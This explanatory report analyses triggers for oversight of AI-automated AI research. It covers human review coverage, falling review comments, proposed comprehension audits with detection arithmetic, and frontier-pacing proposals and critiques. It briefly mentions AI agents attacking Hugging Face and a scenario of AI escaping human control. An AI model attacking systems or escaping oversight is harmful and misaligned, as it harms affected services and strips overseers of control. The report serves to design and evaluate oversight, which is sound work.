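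The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold than Anthropic's. One way for AI to reach the "critical" level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A company whose rate of progress tripled would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

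### Four kinds of trigger

Both policies measure the pace of progress. A trigger based on delegation and review could take one of four forms:

| Kind of trigger | Invented example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | People review less than 90% of changes to training code | Easy to state and check | Gives no warning before the level, and nobody knows the right level |
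| Rate of change | AI output grows much faster than review capacity | Can warn while people still review everything | Goes off at firms with plenty of spare reviewers |
| Combination | AI's role in major decisions and its defect rate both rise | Fewer false alarms | Goes off late, and needs two figures that are hard to collect |
| Failed test | Staff can't explain a change they approved | Tests whether the checking works | Takes experts' time and covers a small sample |

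Chan and colleagues think their metrics are most useful together because each is imperfect alone. They would be significantly concerned if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated research. Either change alone is ambiguous, because a company might give AI a larger role because the AI has improved, or find more defects because it is looking harder. If both happen, the company may be relying more on work that is getting worse.

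Requiring both figures to jump also reduces false alarms. Suppose each figure has a 20% chance of jumping in an ordinary quarter for no important reason, and the jumps are unrelated. An alarm triggered by either figure would go off falsely in 36% of quarters, while one that needs both would do so in 4%. The disadvantage is that the alarm can come late, since some defects take years to discover.

The response to a trigger should depend on how often the trigger is wrong. One that is often wrong can reasonably start an inquiry, as the lowest threshold does for nuclear plants, but it is a poor reason to stop a company's research. A pause needs stronger evidence, or at least a quick way to lift it after a mistake.

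### Why growth can warn earlier than coverage

A hypothetical firm's AI systems produce 1,000 outputs a month, and its staff can review 2,000. AI output doubles every four months, or grows about 19% a month, while review capacity grows 5% a month.

| Months from the start | AI outputs a month | Outputs staff could review | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
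| 3 | 1,682 | 2,315 | 100% |
| 5 | 2,378 | 2,553 | 100% |
| 6 | 2,828 | 2,680 | 95% |
| 9 | 4,757 | 3,103 | 65% |
| 12 | 8,000 | 3,592 | 45% |

Output exceeds review capacity after about five and a half months, and staff can no longer review everything. If the firm reports every quarter and acts only when coverage is below 90%, it doesn't act until month 9, when a third of outputs already go unreviewed. A trigger based on growth could alert the firm at month 3, when output has risen by 68% and capacity by 16%. Staff can still review everything then, and the firm has about two and a half months to respond.

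Growth alone is a crude signal, because a firm that could review 10,000 outputs a month would have a year and a half before it ran out. A better statistic would combine growth with spare capacity:

months of full coverage left = ln(capacity ÷ output) ÷ ln(monthly growth factor of output ÷ monthly growth factor of capacity)

For the firm in the table, this is ln 2 ÷ ln(1.189 ÷ 1.05), or about 5.6 months. By the same formula, doubling the number of reviewers overnight would gain the firm only another 5.6 months. To keep reviewing everything, it would have to increase its review capacity eightfold every year. More realistically, it would have to delegate less or decide which outputs people don't need to read.

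The example is mild by recent standards. Daily changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose twelvefold between May and September 2026. At that rate, a team that began with twice the review capacity it needed and expanded it by 5% a month would have no spare capacity left in a little over five weeks.

Review capacity is harder to measure than output, because a firm could double its reported capacity by halving the time allowed for each review. The firm would first need to set a minimum time or standard for each type of review.

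### Steady coverage with fewer comments

All three triggers based on reported figures could miss a team that reviews everything and understands little of it. The drop in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found between early 2024 and the three quarters up to June 2026 may be a sign of this. They studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that work on AI, and counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

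For ordinary pull requests with no detected use of AI, the share reviewed stayed at about 80% throughout, but human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests in which the researchers did detect AI, the comment rate fell to 36% of that level. A trigger based on the share reviewed would not have detected the decline in comments in the first group.

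The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which the researchers treat as automated fleets, differed much more. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% by the end of the study. Among repositories active throughout the study, the share at the end was about 40%.

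Bodkin and colleagues say the fall in comments suggests reduced attention, and the data support little more than that. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. If code nearly triples and comments per line halve, the total number of comments rises, so reviewers may have been working harder and still falling behind. Comments also became rarer on changes with no detected AI. This may be because the researchers missed a lot of AI use, which they could trace in only 17% of pull requests, or because automated reviewers now make the routine comments that people used to make. Private code at a leading developer could show a different pattern.

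### A minimum level of understanding

If attention can fall while coverage stays the same, a trigger could instead depend on how well people understand the work. Lin, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding people need for meaningful oversight. People would periodically take comprehension tests without AI, and institutions would take corrective action if understanding fell too low.

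According to Bodkin and colleagues, this establishes a general principle but doesn't specify how to apply it to AI developers or what a failure should stop. They propose comprehension audits to fill that gap. Independent auditors would ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it, and a failed audit would halt any release that depends on that research. A failure would count even if nothing had gone wrong yet, as a material weakness in a company's accounts does.

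The unit of an audit is a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs and that somebody is accountable for. It might be a change to how the company trains models, a new dataset, or a finished experiment and its conclusions. One contribution can include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much AI did.

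### How auditors would choose and examine the work

The auditors would need about as much expertise as the staff they examine, and months of access to the company's code, documents and plans. They would follow research as it happened and choose contributions to examine within an agreed budget. They would choose some for their importance, novelty or warning signs, such as very short reviews, and others at random to identify trends across the company.

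Auditors would prepare without telling the contributors. They could skip the meeting if the records already showed that people understood the work, but would have to explain why in a screening report. They couldn't skip it for contributions chosen at random. After notifying a team, the auditors would hold the meeting before its members had time to learn the work from scratch.

The meeting would resemble a thesis defence and last up to about ninety minutes. Contributors would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and how they handled surprising results. They could use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They would also have to say when an answer relied on something they learned after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what contributors understood when they approved it.

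For each important aspect, somebody on the team would have to be able to give adequate answers, but no one person would have to know everything. The standard would be highest for the design, the software's behaviour and the research process. Contributors would need to know the findings and their analysis well. They would not have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. An honest scientific misjudgement would not count as a failure.

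The paper gives two fictional examples, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team answers general questions about its design well and fails only when an auditor asks a follow-up question. Auditors would therefore be free to depart from their agenda.

### Grades, pauses and appeals

| Result | Typical reason | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Somebody could answer on every important aspect | Optional recommendations |
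| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical area, or one left by a colleague who quit | The responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline, and auditors check |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important area | Everything that depends on the work stays unreleased, inside and outside the company, until auditors verify a remedy |
| Unable to assess | The team did not meet the auditors in time | The same restrictions, until the meeting happens |

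Repeated failures would have heavier consequences. The company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything, withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals would not face discipline or lower performance ratings, because people who feared for their jobs would have more reason to cheat.

Contributors could correct a draft of the report before the auditors published it within the company. They or their managers could then appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board would rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team under review could study before a second examination. The restrictions would stay in place during the appeal.

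The company's own engineering and research leaders would enforce the pause while auditors monitored compliance. This is a weak point because those leaders would often have wanted the release. Bodkin and colleagues favour a legal mandate in the medium term, partly because competing companies might otherwise weaken the audits.

### How many audits would reveal a problem

Suppose that a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. An auditor who picks one at random has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking one that passes. If the picks are independent, the probability that all *n* audits pass is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

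detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give 1 − 0.9^22, or 90.2%, while 21 would give 89.1%. The numbers of audits in the paper all match this formula:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small number of audits can therefore expose a widespread problem but can't rule one out. If a company passed all 22 audits, as many as one in eight of its contributions might still fail (at 95% confidence). The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only 70% of failures, the chance of finding at least one in 22 audits would fall from 90% to 80%.

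Auditors can also fail teams that understand their work. If they wrongly failed 2% of such teams, the chance of at least one wrongful failure in 22 audits would be 36%. This is why the appeals process matters, as does the rule that a first failure stops only what depends on the audited work.

Nobody has yet run a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time external auditors, who would spend about two weeks learning the company's systems and then conduct roughly two audits a week. They estimate it would take around 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, excluding onboarding and setting up access. Failures in the pilot wouldn't stop any development. The pilot would test, among other things, whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time.

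A pilot that found no gaps could mean that staff understood their work or that the audit was too easy. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between the two. To tell them apart, the pilot could include a few employees who had studied a contribution for only a day, without telling the auditors which ones. If those employees also passed, the audit would be too easy.

Even a reliable audit would cover only one source of danger. A team could understand its training method thoroughly and still produce a model it couldn't control. A more basic objection is that AI reviewers may eventually check AI research better than people can. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that relying on AI reviewers is safe, and that until somebody does, companies should keep requiring people to understand the research.

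### Proposals to slow development

Other proposals would slow AI development directly, regardless of how much people understand. In AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), Eli Lifland and three colleagues define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Their proposals include capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research and requiring companies to wait before using a new model for AI research.

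A computing cap is a fixed-level trigger on an input that outsiders can verify fairly easily, but it limits research less as research becomes more efficient. If researchers learned to run the same experiments with half the computing, a cap at today's level would let them run twice as many.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known case for pacing, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI's growing role in building its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer, and that the agents' attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to work on safety. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies,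 and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI improving itself. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

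Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei credited this delay with helping staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The delay seems to have produced useful work, but "satisfied" is not a threshold an outsider could check.

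Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations, the waits would have delayed this by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by roughly 12 to 18 months. Both figures are probably too high, because staff could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. Häggström thinks Anthropic should abandon the project altogether, whatever its competitors do.

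A waiting period would be more valuable if it could end only after the company passed a test. At two comprehension audits a week, auditors could complete 4 in 14 days and would have a 34% chance of finding a problem that affected one contribution in ten. In 60 days they could complete 17 and would have an 83% chance. A 90% chance would require 22 audits, which would take 77 days and fall within Amodei's proposed range. Bodkin and colleagues note that none of the pacing proposals they reviewed makes people's understanding a condition for continuing.

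Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A company that decided for itself which models qualified could also weaken the rule by dividing one large improvement into several small ones to avoid most of the waiting.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects more broadly to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The objection applies well to the 14-day wait and to Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company decides when it has reached its own threshold. It applies less to the proposed legislation, which would give an agency power over the waiting period. Amodei also wants federal law to leave states free to impose stricter rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but calls even the best safety practices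 Anthropic is aiming for "woefully inadequate".

### Doubts about red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the views of 25 researchers. According to Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers were sceptical about defining effective limits, or "red lines", for it. One argued that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

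A regulator can precisely define a threshold such as human review of 90% of changes to training code, but no one has shown that this threshold separates safe levels of review from dangerous ones. AI could also make a dangerous advance in a few changes that people had carefully reviewed.

Vaguer limits can take months to interpret, which may make them of little use in a field that moves this fast. Anthropic's threshold is close to the danger the researcher described, but METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed it, about four months before Anthropic announced that it had.

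Bodkin and colleagues would avoid the problem by asking whether people understand the work, which doesn't require predicting an intelligence explosion. Understanding is easier to test than an abstract danger, though people could pass and still not know much about what the finished model might do. Another answer is to use precise limits only to start inquiries. If coverage fell to 89% and inspectors found that the unreviewed changes were trivial, the company would have lost a few days of staff time. If they found unreviewed changes to the code that trains the company's next model, that would be a much better reason to stop the training run than the percentage alone.
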